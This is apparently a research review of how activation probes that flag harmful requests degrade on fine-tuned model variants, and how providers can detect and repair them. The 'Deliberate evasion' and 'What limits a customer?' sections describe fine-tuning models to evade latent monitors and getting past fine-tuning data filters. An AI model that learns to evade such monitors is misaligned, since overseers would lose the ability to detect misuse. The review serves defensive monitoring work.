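It is also unclear what the new probes detect. In one example, the trained Llama model turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers see this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But a probe that had only learned to react to alarming words would produce the same scores, and in deployment it might flag the recipe.

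Results for honesty were similar. Training Qwen3-14B against updated dishonesty probes raised its score on an honesty benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and new linear probes for dishonesty still had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

In the experiment most relevant to customised variants, the researchers fine-tuned four of the safer Llama models again, on 400 conversations. Even when all the conversations were harmless, the safety gains disappeared. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91, while the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has ordinary refusal training, stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small adapter that made the models safer. A provider that had made its released model safer with such an adapter would therefore still need to monitor its customers' variants. The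 researchers did not test whether a probe fitted before the second round of fine-tuning still worked after it.

There is also some evidence that updating the probe won't always be enough. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* reports that a very small network can learn to defeat linear probes that adapt during its training, at least in some configurations. We don't yet know whether large language models would do the same under longer or stronger training, because the main study trained for only 50 steps and penalised straying from the original model.

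Training can also use a probe's score without minimising it. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a probe estimates how risky each batch of fine-tuning data is, and training keeps the model closer to its original behaviour on the risky batches. A fine-tuning service could do this, since the provider runs the training.

### Toxicity in a smaller model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on toxic online comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. In the second, called preference training, the model generated five replies to each comment, and they used the probe to pick the least and most toxic, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. This second method used the probe only to choose examples, so no gradient passed through it.

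They then measured AUROC for the original probe, probes not used in training, and probes refitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Original probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning against one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
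| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

After the model was fine-tuned against the probe, refitting the probe raised its AUROC from 0.942 to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies and mostly preserved their order, much as in the frozen-probe experiment. But the pressure on the probe was weak. The difference between 38% and 35% is three replies in a sample of 100.

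Refitted probes did worst after preference training that didn't use a probe, reaching only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's choices favours keeping the features the probe reads. The low score could also come from a shortage of toxic examples. If 11% of replies are toxic, a set of 500 contains only about 55 to fit a new probe on. The study used one small model and one random seed, and its authors call the results noisy, so it can't settle the cause.

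Their appendix helps interpret the 90° rotation in the larger study. Ten probes fitted to different sets of 500 examples from the same unchanged model had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76°. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions even if the model's representation of toxicity hasn't moved. The larger study fitted its probes differently, so the comparison is loose, but some of its 90° rotation could be due to refitting.

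If training against a probe can make it less reliable, a developer might train against one probe and reserve another for monitoring. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on a particular probe leaves other, uncorrelated probes useful. Preliminary experiments in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* suggest that this isn't guaranteed. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a deception probe worse, and vice versa. A developer would therefore have to test the reserved probe again after training.

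### Deliberate evasion

The findings are less reassuring when someone fine-tunes a model to escape detection than when a developer fine-tunes it to make it safer. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports, in its review of earlier work, that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade monitors it never encountered in training. In the paper's own experiments, an update aimed at one category of harm sometimes reduced detection of that category without triggering a check based on benign prompts. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that monitors refitted on a fine-tuned model's ordinary activations were accurate on ordinary text but still easy to evade.

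Keenan and colleagues tested monitors for general concepts, such as physics or sarcasm, rather than for harmful requests. The update aimed at a single category succeeded for only one of the three categories tried, and in three of five runs. A check with labelled harmful prompts detected the update.

Fine-tuning aimed at the probe changes what a provider can conclude from a refitting test. After ordinary fine-tuning, it is reassuring if a refitted probe does well on ordinary prompts. If the customer set out to evade the probe, the same result provides little reassurance, because the probe may fail only on inputs the test doesn't contain.

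If a provider runs 300 harmful prompts through a variant and the probe flags them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it would miss is about 1%, provided that real harmful prompts resemble the test prompts. That assumption is reasonable for accidental drift, since a customer who trains a model on support tickets does not choose which harmful prompts the probe will miss. But an attacker only needs the probe to miss the requests they intend to make, which may not resemble the test prompts.

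Averages can hide such a failure even if the test includes the right subject. Suppose one category makes up 2% of the harmful test prompts, and fine-tuning leaves the probe unable to tell it from benign text. The overall true-positive rate falls by at most two percentage points, and AUROC by about 0.01. Duan's limit for a big drop was 0.05, so the variant would pass.

Good results on ordinary test prompts are therefore evidence that a probe still works after accidental drift, but not that it would work against an adversary. Testing more prompts of the same kind only makes the estimate of drift more precise.

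### What limits a customer?

A customer of a fine-tuning service has far less control than the researchers in these experiments. The developer study used gradients computed through the probe, which require the probe's weights and the model's activations. The attacker in the study of frozen guardrail probes knew the probe, its layer and its threshold, and controlled the weights of the update. A customer normally has none of this information or control, and the provider screens the training examples and runs the training.

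Researchers have tested some of these limits more than others. Keeping a probe secret makes it harder to fine-tune a model to evade it, but secrecy would protect less if evasion learned against one monitor also worked on monitors the attacker hadn't seen. A customer whose requests are blocked also learns something about what the probe flags.

Researchers have tested screening more directly, though not with probes. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *No, of Course I Can!* that OpenAI and Anthropic filter overtly harmful fine-tuning data. The researchers still got past the safeguards on production models from both companies. The encoded training files in CIFR can also get past a content filter, but they were not designed to evade a probe.

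Provider-run training is probably the strongest of the three limits, because it prevents the customer from choosing the objective. But none of these studies measured how much a customer could degrade a misuse probe just by choosing the training examples, so their results may overstate what a customer can do by an unknown amount.

A host that accepts finished adapters can't screen or control the training, so it depends on keeping its probe secret and testing each adapter. If it uses a published probe for an open model, the customer can examine the probe, so the host can rely only on testing.

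## How can a provider tell which variants need attention?

A provider with hundreds of customised variants can rank them by predicted risk before testing any, or run a fixed set of prompts through each one and measure what has changed. Predicting risk takes less work, but only measurement can distinguish between two adapters of the same kind, and how well it does so depends on the prompts. The provider can use benign prompts to check whether false alarms have become more common, but it needs labelled harmful prompts to check directly whether the probe still catches misuse.

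### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan trained regression and decision-tree models to predict how much AUROC a frozen probe would lose after an update, and whether the loss would reach 0.05. All the inputs were available before anyone ran the updated model:

- the model, the kind of update, its training subject, the property monitored and the layer
- the probe's results on the released model, such as its AUROC and the share of positive prompts it caught at a low false-positive rate
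- the geometry of the released model's activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages and the spread within each class, along with the length of the probe's weight vector.

A predictor could score well just by memorising that QLoRA is bad for privacy probes. Duan therefore compared it with eight lookup tables, which predict the average loss of similar past cases, such as all those with the same update, layer and property. If no past case matches, a lookup table uses a broader average. Duan also tested the predictor on groups of cases excluded from its training. The table below gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the actual order.

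| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan had decided that the predictor would succeed if it gained at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and it did so in three. It missed the margin on unseen models, where it had only one model to learn from. Most of its accuracy came from the basic facts in the first group of inputs. In a separate comparison, these alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.703.

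If a provider could check only 30% of cases, choosing those with the highest predicted risk would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using the best lookup table or choosing at random. Duan does not specify which comparison gives the 38-point difference. If it is random selection, which would catch about 30% of the drops, the predictor caught about 68%.

Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". Its average error was 0.024, about half the limit of 0.05, so a probe with a predicted loss of 0.03 could easily be past the limit. A more basic problem is that none of the predictor's inputs come from the adapter's weights. Two customers who train LoRA adapters on general instructions get the same prediction, even if only one adapter damages the probe.

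The benchmark may also overstate how well the predictor would rank customers. Duan calculated each correlation within the group left out. When that group was a single update, the test could only compare that update's effects across properties, layers and models. A provider with one misuse probe at one layer of one model needs to know which updates are worst for that probe. If all its customers use LoRA, the only predictor input that differs between them is the training subject, and the benchmark's adapters covered three subjects. The predictor may therefore be more useful for deciding which of several probes to check first than which customers to check.

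### Estimating the false-positive rate from benign prompts

Shire and Kim propose a check that runs the variant in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. It needs a benign reference set, for which they use the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T. The check has four steps:

1. Calculate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the probe's scores for these prompts on the released model.
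2. Run the same prompts through the variant, score them with the frozen probe, and calculate the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed, estimate the share of each that lies above T, and divide the new share by the old one:

   G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

4. Flag the variant if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, which means that the estimated false-positive rate has at least doubled or at least halved.

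For example, suppose that benign prompts on the released model have a mean score of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, and that T is 0.66. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. On a variant, the mean rises to −3.2 and the standard deviation to 2.2. The threshold is now only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of the distribution lies beyond it. G is about 4, so the check flags the variant.

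The check needs both the mean and the standard deviation. In this example, the rise in the mean alone would give a G of 2.7, while the wider spread alone would give 1.7, which is below the limit. If the mean had instead fallen by 0.8 with no change in spread, G would be 0.32, and the check would flag the variant because the probe had become too permissive.

With a reference set of about 200 benign prompts, estimating the share that score above the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of their scores separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting them directly. If the threshold is set so that 1% of benign prompts score above it, only about two of the 200 start above it, and two more would look like a doubling, whereas the mean and standard deviation use all 200 scores.

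### How well does the check work?

Shire and Kim tested the check on seven pairs of public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six pairs consisted of a base model and its chat version, and the seventh was Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted probes for harmful prompts to the earlier model of each pair, at every second layer, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. This gave 156 cases. They counted a case as damaged if the real false-positive rate, measured on separate benign prompts, had at least doubled or halved. About two thirds of the cases were damaged.

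They compared the check with four alternatives. The AUROC rule uses Duan's limits, a fall of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the distributions of benign scores before and after the update. Average thresholded confidence is a published method for estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
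|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | above 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 cases, because most of these updates moved the scores past the threshold without changing their order much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, can flag changes too small to matter. With 1,000 prompts before and after an update, if every score rose by a fifth of a standard deviation, the test would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, although the false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.7%.

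The choice of check makes a large practical difference when most variants are healthy. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000 variants are damaged and that the rates in the table apply. The estimated-rate check would flag 92 damaged variants and 92 healthy ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag 97 damaged variants and about 411 healthy ones. The AUROC rule would flag only two of the damaged variants.

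With the 1,000 prompts used here, the direct count performed about as well as the estimated-rate check, so a provider with a large reference set could use either. Average thresholded confidence ranked the cases slightly better than the estimated rate did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952, so its poor detection may be due to where its limits were set rather than a lack of information.

The check did worse on some models than it did overall. It flagged only about one in three damaged layers for Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, and it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers for the two Llama base models. Both results come from small groups of layers.

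Treating the scores as normally distributed also causes errors. When Shire and Kim added fixed amounts to the scores in a simulation, the check flagged 95.1% of damaged cases but cleared only 56.8% of undamaged ones. At least 80% of the false alarms came from downward shifts. Shire and Kim suspected that real benign scores have more extreme high values than a normal distribution, so a downward shift removes fewer false positives than the formula predicts. Three of the four predictions they drew from this explanation held and one failed.

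### Results on LoRA adapters

A second experiment is closer to customisation, though it used only one released model, Mistral-7B v0.1. Shire and Kim trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on three datasets, for 25, 100 and 400 steps each. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain safety training examples. The nine adapters, with 17 layers each, gave 153 cases.

Overall, the check flagged 95.9% of the damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of the rest. But nearly all the damage came from the safety adapters. On the Alpaca adapters, which most resemble ordinary customisation, it flagged only 11.1% of damaged cases. That figure is very imprecise, because an average of only 1.7 of the 51 Alpaca cases were damaged. Many were probably close to the limit, since even the worst layer's false-positive rate averaged only 1.6 times its target after 25 steps and 1.4 times after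 100. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the check detects large shifts, but provides little evidence about whether it detects moderate ones caused by everyday fine-tuning.

The high clearance rate is also uncertain. Some of the HH-harmless training conversations contained prompts from the evaluation. When Shire and Kim removed those prompts, the clearance rate for the six safety adapters fell from 98.7% to 78.4%. About two thirds of the fall came from cases that now counted as undamaged. Shire and Kim could not explain the rest, and a prediction they made about its cause was wrong.

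### Why not measure how far the activations have moved?

A provider might prefer a general measure of how much fine-tuning has changed a model, since one number could then serve every probe. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of prompts is arranged in two models' activation spaces. Let X and Y be matrices of the two models' activations, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

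CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

CKA subtracts each model's mean activation before comparing the two models, which removes a kind of change that often breaks a threshold. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, CKA stays at 1 however many benign prompts cross the threshold. In Shire and Kim's comparison of Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled at the layer they had chosen for the probe. For Mistral-7B and its chat version, the lowest CKA was still 0.918, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%.

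The angle between the old and new harmful–benign directions is a poor substitute too, because it did not predict which of Tsatsos's probes would lose accuracy. Measuring it also requires running labelled harmful and benign prompts through the variant, and a provider that has those prompts can measure the probe's error rates directly.

A provider could also measure the angle between the probe's direction and the average movement of benign prompts, but the Mistral adapters show that this can mislead without the distance moved. After 25 steps, benign prompts had moved at about 88° to the probe's direction with PKU-SafeRLHF training and about 90° with Alpaca training. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe, but the PKU-SafeRLHF one was 51 units long, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates, so its component along the probe was about 2.1 units. The Alpaca component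 was about 0.04. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21 times its target with the PKU-SafeRLHF adapter and 1.6 times with the Alpaca one.

### A scanner for altered safety training

Some variants need attention because their makers have removed the model's refusals, even if the probe still works. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Google Cloud for finding such models. It takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre graphics processor, so a host could run it on every adapter it receives.

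The scanner uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three subjects, such as a request for instructions to build an explosive device paired with one for a birdhouse. At a middle layer, the scanner finds the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and measures the gap between the two classes along that direction in standard deviations. A gap above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that safety training is absent. If the provider has a trusted original to compare with, the scanner also checks that the cosine similarity between the original's direction and the variant's exceeds 0.8 and that the gap has changed by less than 20%.

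Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, classifying each model with limits set on the other 13. The scanner was right for 10 of the 14, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

| Model | Gap | Compliance with 20 harmful requests | Scanner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 1.39 | 95% | reported no safety training in a model labelled as instruction-tuned |
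| Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 | 93% | gave a more severe rating than the label |
| Abliterated Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 | 100% | passed it |
| DarkIdol (an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.45 | 97% | passed it |

In the first two cases, the scanner's verdict matches the model's behaviour better than the label does. The last two are real misses. Messenger reports that the comparison with the original model catches the Gemma variant. But at the layer the scanner selected, the published similarity is 0.83 and the gap changed by about 15%. Both are within the stated limits, so the comparison should not have flagged the variant. Neither check catches DarkIdol, because its activations still separate harmful from harmless requests even though it answers almost all the harmful ones.

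The measurements are noisy. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, 62% of the confidence intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger advises against using the scanner as the only safety check and recommends testing the model's replies as well.

A misuse probe can work on a model that the scanner rejects. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 0.69, but Shire and Kim's probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.917. They used thousands of training prompts and averaged the activations over all tokens, while the scanner uses 16 pairs and the last token. DarkIdol passes the scan but hardly ever refuses, so a working probe would be especially valuable there. Its large gap suggests that harmful requests are still detectable, but the scan can't show whether a frozen probe would detect them, because the scanner fits a new direction to each model and uses no probe threshold.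 A provider can therefore use the scanner as a coarse screen for altered safety training, but it doesn't replace testing the probe.

### What benign prompts can't reveal

A provider can use benign prompts to detect indirectly that a probe is missing more harmful ones, if scores on both fall together. This apparently happened between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. A frozen probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, while the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. A provider that saw the drop in false positives would have good reason to suspect that detection had fallen too.

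But harmful scores can also fall while benign scores stay the same. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.66, if harmful prompts have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the probe catches 75% of them. If their mean falls to 0 on a variant, the probe catches only 37%. G is exactly 1 because the benign scores haven't changed, so the check misses the drop, and a larger benign reference set would not help.

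The provider needs to run harmful prompts with known labels through each variant and count how many the frozen probe still catches. It should report the results by category, because an overall average can hide a loss in one category.

Shire and Kim tried such a check on the updates described earlier, which were designed to hide one category of harm from the probe. They held back 99, 71 and 47 harmful prompts for the three categories attacked. For each variant, they measured how much the share of prompts caught had fallen in each category and used the largest fall as the warning signal. In eight of the 15 variants with the stronger form of the attack, the probe's detection of the targeted category fell by at least 10 percentage points. The labelled check flagged all eight, including the three that both the AUROC rule and the estimated-rate check had missed.

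This result is encouraging but weak. Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the results of the attack, so it was not a prediction. They report no false alarms in 603 tests of harmless updates, but they chose the warning level to produce that result. The tests also came from only three harmless adapters, each rescored on 201 divisions of the data, so they are a poor guide to the false-alarm rate across customers. The check was better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases.

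The check covers only the categories in its prompt set. If a provider has prompts only about biological weapons and malware, it could miss a loss of detection for fraud. Small categories also give coarse results, because a fall of 10 percentage points in a category of 50 prompts reflects a change in only five of them.

The prompts should also be private, even if no customer is malicious. A customer may train on a widely circulated public safety dataset without knowing that the provider uses it for testing. This kind of overlap occurred with the HH-harmless adapter. By 400 steps, its training conversations had included 763 prompts from the study's own data, although the researchers had already removed thousands of overlapping examples. A variant trained on the test prompts may treat them differently from new requests of the same kind, in which case the results would not represent real misuse.

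Keeping the test prompts secret matters even more against a deliberate attacker. Someone who knew the prompts could train a variant so that the probe still gives them high scores but gives other harmful requests low ones. Shire and Kim did not test this kind of attack, and their test prompts came from public datasets.

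## How can a stale probe be repaired, and does the repair hold?

A provider that finds a stale probe on a customer's variant can change the threshold, the input scaling, the activations that go into the probe, or the probe itself. The table lists five repairs, roughly from the least work to the most.

| Repair | Data needed | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | stored benign prompts | the false-positive rate | lost detection |
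| Carry over the threshold's rank | unlabelled traffic | a common shift or stretch of the scores | lost detection, and errors if misuse becomes more or less common |
| Re-estimate the input scaling | harmful and benign prompts in the original proportions | shifts and stretches of single coordinates | rotation |
| Realign the activations | unlabelled prompts run through both models | rotation | errors at the old threshold |
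| Refit the probe | labelled prompts | rotation and changes in scatter | only what the layer no longer encodes |

### Resetting the threshold

The provider runs its benign reference set through the variant, scores every prompt with the probe, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, that is the tenth-highest score. The probe's weights and input scaling do not change. The provider must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't apply to a new variant.

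Shire and Kim tested resetting the threshold on their seven pairs of base models and successors, using two datasets for two of the pairs, for a total of nine tests. Resetting it with the stored prompts that had set the original threshold returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its 1% target. With fresh prompts from the same source, the rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A reset also brought the rate within a factor of two of its target in all nine tests of a small nonlinear probe.

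The reset does not restore lost detection. On the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. On the chat version it caught 79.1%, but only because scores had risen so much that it also flagged 15% of benign prompts. After the reset it caught 35.1%, slightly less than on the base model. In most of the other tests, detection after the reset was close to or above its original level. The loss can be far larger where fine-tuning has rotated the harmful–benign direction, as it was for the direction that Llorente-Saguer transferred to the Gemma-3 chat model.

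The results of 0.96 to 1.02 are averages over many random divisions of the benign prompts, but a provider resets each variant's threshold only once, so a single result can vary more. If the true scores are continuous and the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the share of new benign prompts above it follows a beta distribution, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.7%. For the same 1% target, the range is 0.1% to 2.8% with 200 prompts and 0.7% to 1.3% with 5,000. To be at least 95% sure of staying under 1% with 1,000 prompts, a provider has to use the fifth-highest score, which lowers the expected rate to 0.5% but means the probe detects somewhat less misuse.

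The new threshold is right only for traffic that resembles the reference set. A frozen probe's false-positive rate on benign WildGuardMix prompts rose by only about 17% between Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, but the probe flagged the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest 2.2 times as often as it had on Phi-3-mini. Resetting the threshold using the WildGuardMix prompts would have moved it very little and left most of the XSTest increase in place. Similarly, a customer whose staff ask legitimate questions about malware could see a false-positive rate much too high on its own requests, even if the rate is correct on the provider's reference set. The provider also has to protect the reference set from tampering, since anyone who can alter it can influence the threshold.

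*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned models on a few examples and found that setting a threshold on benign prompts alone improved overall accuracy in many cases but reduced it in some.

### Carrying the threshold's rank over

A provider without a benign reference set could use ordinary traffic to reset the threshold. The provider would count how many of 1,000 recent prompts score above the threshold on the released model, then set the variant's threshold so that the same number score above it on the variant. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the method brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

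Resetting the threshold to flag the same number of prompts works badly if the share of harmful prompts changes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the probe flags 17, of which 7 are harmful and 10 benign. If 50 of the variant's 1,000 prompts are harmful, a threshold that still flags only 17 can catch at most 34% of them. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 32%. When the share was 25%, detection was only 4% to 7%.

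This matters for customised variants, because one customer's users may be much more or less likely to send harmful requests than the public. Running the same saved batch of traffic through both models would avoid the problem, because both would receive the same share of harmful prompts. The provider would have to store users' prompts, but not label them.

### Re-estimating the input scaling

If the probe scales each coordinate to z = (x − m)/d, the provider can recompute the stored mean m and standard deviation d on the variant and leave the weights, constant and threshold unchanged. If fine-tuning has added the same vector to every activation, the new means remove it. The new standard deviations undo any stretching of individual coordinates. Because coordinates may have stretched by different amounts, this repair can change the order of the scores and so improve AUROC, which changing the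 threshold cannot do. The repair does not undo a rotation that mixes coordinates.

The prompts used to recompute the scaling must contain harmful and benign examples in the same proportions as the original training set. When Shire and Kim used the balanced set they had trained the probe on, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used simulated live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. Purely benign prompts produced a similar overshoot. In eight of the nine tests, scaling from either the simulated traffic or the benign prompts was worse than no repair.

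Recomputing a probe's scaling from benign prompts alone can raise its false-positive rate if the threshold isn't updated. Suppose a probe reads one coordinate, x, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. In a balanced set, the overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so a threshold at x = 2.33, which flags 1% of benign prompts, becomes z = 0.94 after scaling. If the provider recomputes the scaling from benign prompts alone, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The same threshold of z = 0.94 then corresponds to x = 0.94, and the probe flags 17% of benign prompts, even though the model hasn't changed.

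With balanced prompts, correcting the means alone accounted for about 76% of the improvement across the seven pairs tested on Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, though the share could not be estimated reliably for most individual pairs. The overall result fits the evidence that fine-tuning often shifts all activations by the same vector.

### Mapping activations back

Realignment keeps the original probe and corrects its input activations. The provider runs a set of prompts, which need no labels, through the released model and the variant, and records the paired activations at the probe's layer. It then fits a map from the variant's activations to the released model's and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. The theorem by Lee and Kondor described earlier gives a reason to expect a simple map to work, but it assumes that the two models produce identical outputs, so on a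 fine-tuned variant such a map is at best approximate.

Let xᵢ be the released model's activation for prompt i and yᵢ the variant's, after subtracting each model's average over the reference prompts. Ridge regression finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ |xᵢ − A yᵢ|² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and λ is a positive number that penalises large entries. The solution is

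A = (Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ)(Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The orthogonal Procrustes problem allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix Q that minimises

Σ |xᵢ − Q yᵢ|² subject to QᵀQ = I

The provider solves it by computing the singular value decomposition Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ = USVᵀ and setting Q = UVᵀ. In both cases, the provider subtracts the variant's average from a new activation, applies the matrix, and adds the released model's average.

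Ridge regression can correct stretching as well as rotation, but it is far less constrained. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the matrix A contains 16.8 million numbers. A thousand prompts cover at most 999 of those dimensions once the average is subtracted. The ridge map sends the remaining dimensions to zero, while Procrustes rotates them arbitrarily.

For a linear probe, a finished map adds nothing to the cost of running the model. The score of a mapped activation is w·(Ah) plus a constant, which equals (Aᵀw)·h plus the same constant, so the provider can fold the map into a new set of 4,096 weights. Writing out Aᵀw for the ridge map gives

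Aᵀw = (Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

Realigning the variant's whole activation space and then applying one linear probe is equivalent to training a new probe on the variant's activations by ridge regression, with the old probe's scores in place of human labels. The full alignment matrix is still useful to a provider with several probes at the same layer, because the same matrix works for all of them.

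### Duan's repair experiment

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four properties in the benchmark, under three updates. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test sets, but does not describe the fitting method.

The experiment also defined three repairs that take more work than realignment: recalibrating the scores, fitting a new probe on a few labels, and retraining in full. It assigned each cell the repair that took the least work and either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Of the 216 cells, 105 had not lost enough AUROC to need repair. Realignment met the criterion in all of the other 111, so the experiment does not show how well the other repairs compare.

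| Property | Cells needing repair, of 54 | Loss before repair | AUROC on the released model | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | mainly under safety training | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | 0.013–0.045 | not given | not given |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | 0.001–0.010 | not given | not given |

Two controls tested whether any transformation of the activations would have helped. Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation in one, and in the other fitted the map to shuffled pairs, so that one prompt's activation on the variant was matched with a different prompt's activation on the released model. Under both controls, the probes performed much worse than with no repair. The benefit therefore came from the real correspondence between the two models' activations.

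The success criterion is lenient. Under the normal model used earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 50% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. If its AUROC fell to 0.85 and a repair recovered half the loss, bringing it to 0.90, it would catch about 30%. A probe at 0.70 would catch only 6%. The recovered AUROCs for privacy and harmfulness far exceed what the criterion required, so they are stronger evidence than the count of 111 out of 111. But Duan describes them as the best label-free results, so they may be slightly too high if the best was chosen on the test prompts.

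### Why a realigned probe can still fail

Shire and Kim fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on 1,000 stored benign prompts, then measured false-positive rates with the original probe and threshold unchanged. The table shows how many of the nine cases in each setting had a false-positive rate more than 1.5 times the target or less than two thirds of it.

| Setting | After ridge | After Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
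| First group: base models and their successors | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second group: mostly updates between chat models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In the second group, the ridge map made at least six reasonably accurate thresholds inaccurate. Without any repair, the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in only three of the nine cases. The harm did not show up in AUROC, which passed Shire and Kim's test, based on Duan's limits, for both maps in every case.

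These results are compatible with Duan's because AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can recover even when the old threshold no longer works. A probe realigned with a ridge map predicts the old scores, and imperfect predictions tend to be closer to the average than the true values, so its scores will usually be less spread out. In the earlier example, benign scores had a mean of −4, harmful scores a mean of 2, and both a standard deviation of 2. The threshold of 0.66 flagged 1% of benign and 75% of harmful prompts, and the AUROC was 0.983. Suppose that fine-tuning damages this probe, and realignment restores the order of the scores perfectly but shrinks them all by 20% towards −4. AUROC returns to 0.983, a full recovery by Duan's measure, but the old threshold now flags only 0.18% of benign prompts and 53% of harmful ones.

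Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim had predicted that Procrustes, which preserves lengths, would keep the threshold more accurate than ridge. In a related comparison across all layers, Procrustes did better in six of seven pairs for weakly regularised probes (fitted with only a light penalty on large weights), but in only two of seven for the more strongly regularised probes used in most of the study. Another difference between the papers is that Duan repaired probes that had lost a lot of AUROC, whereas none of Shire and Kim's probes was stale by Duan's limits, so realignment had little ranking accuracy to restore.

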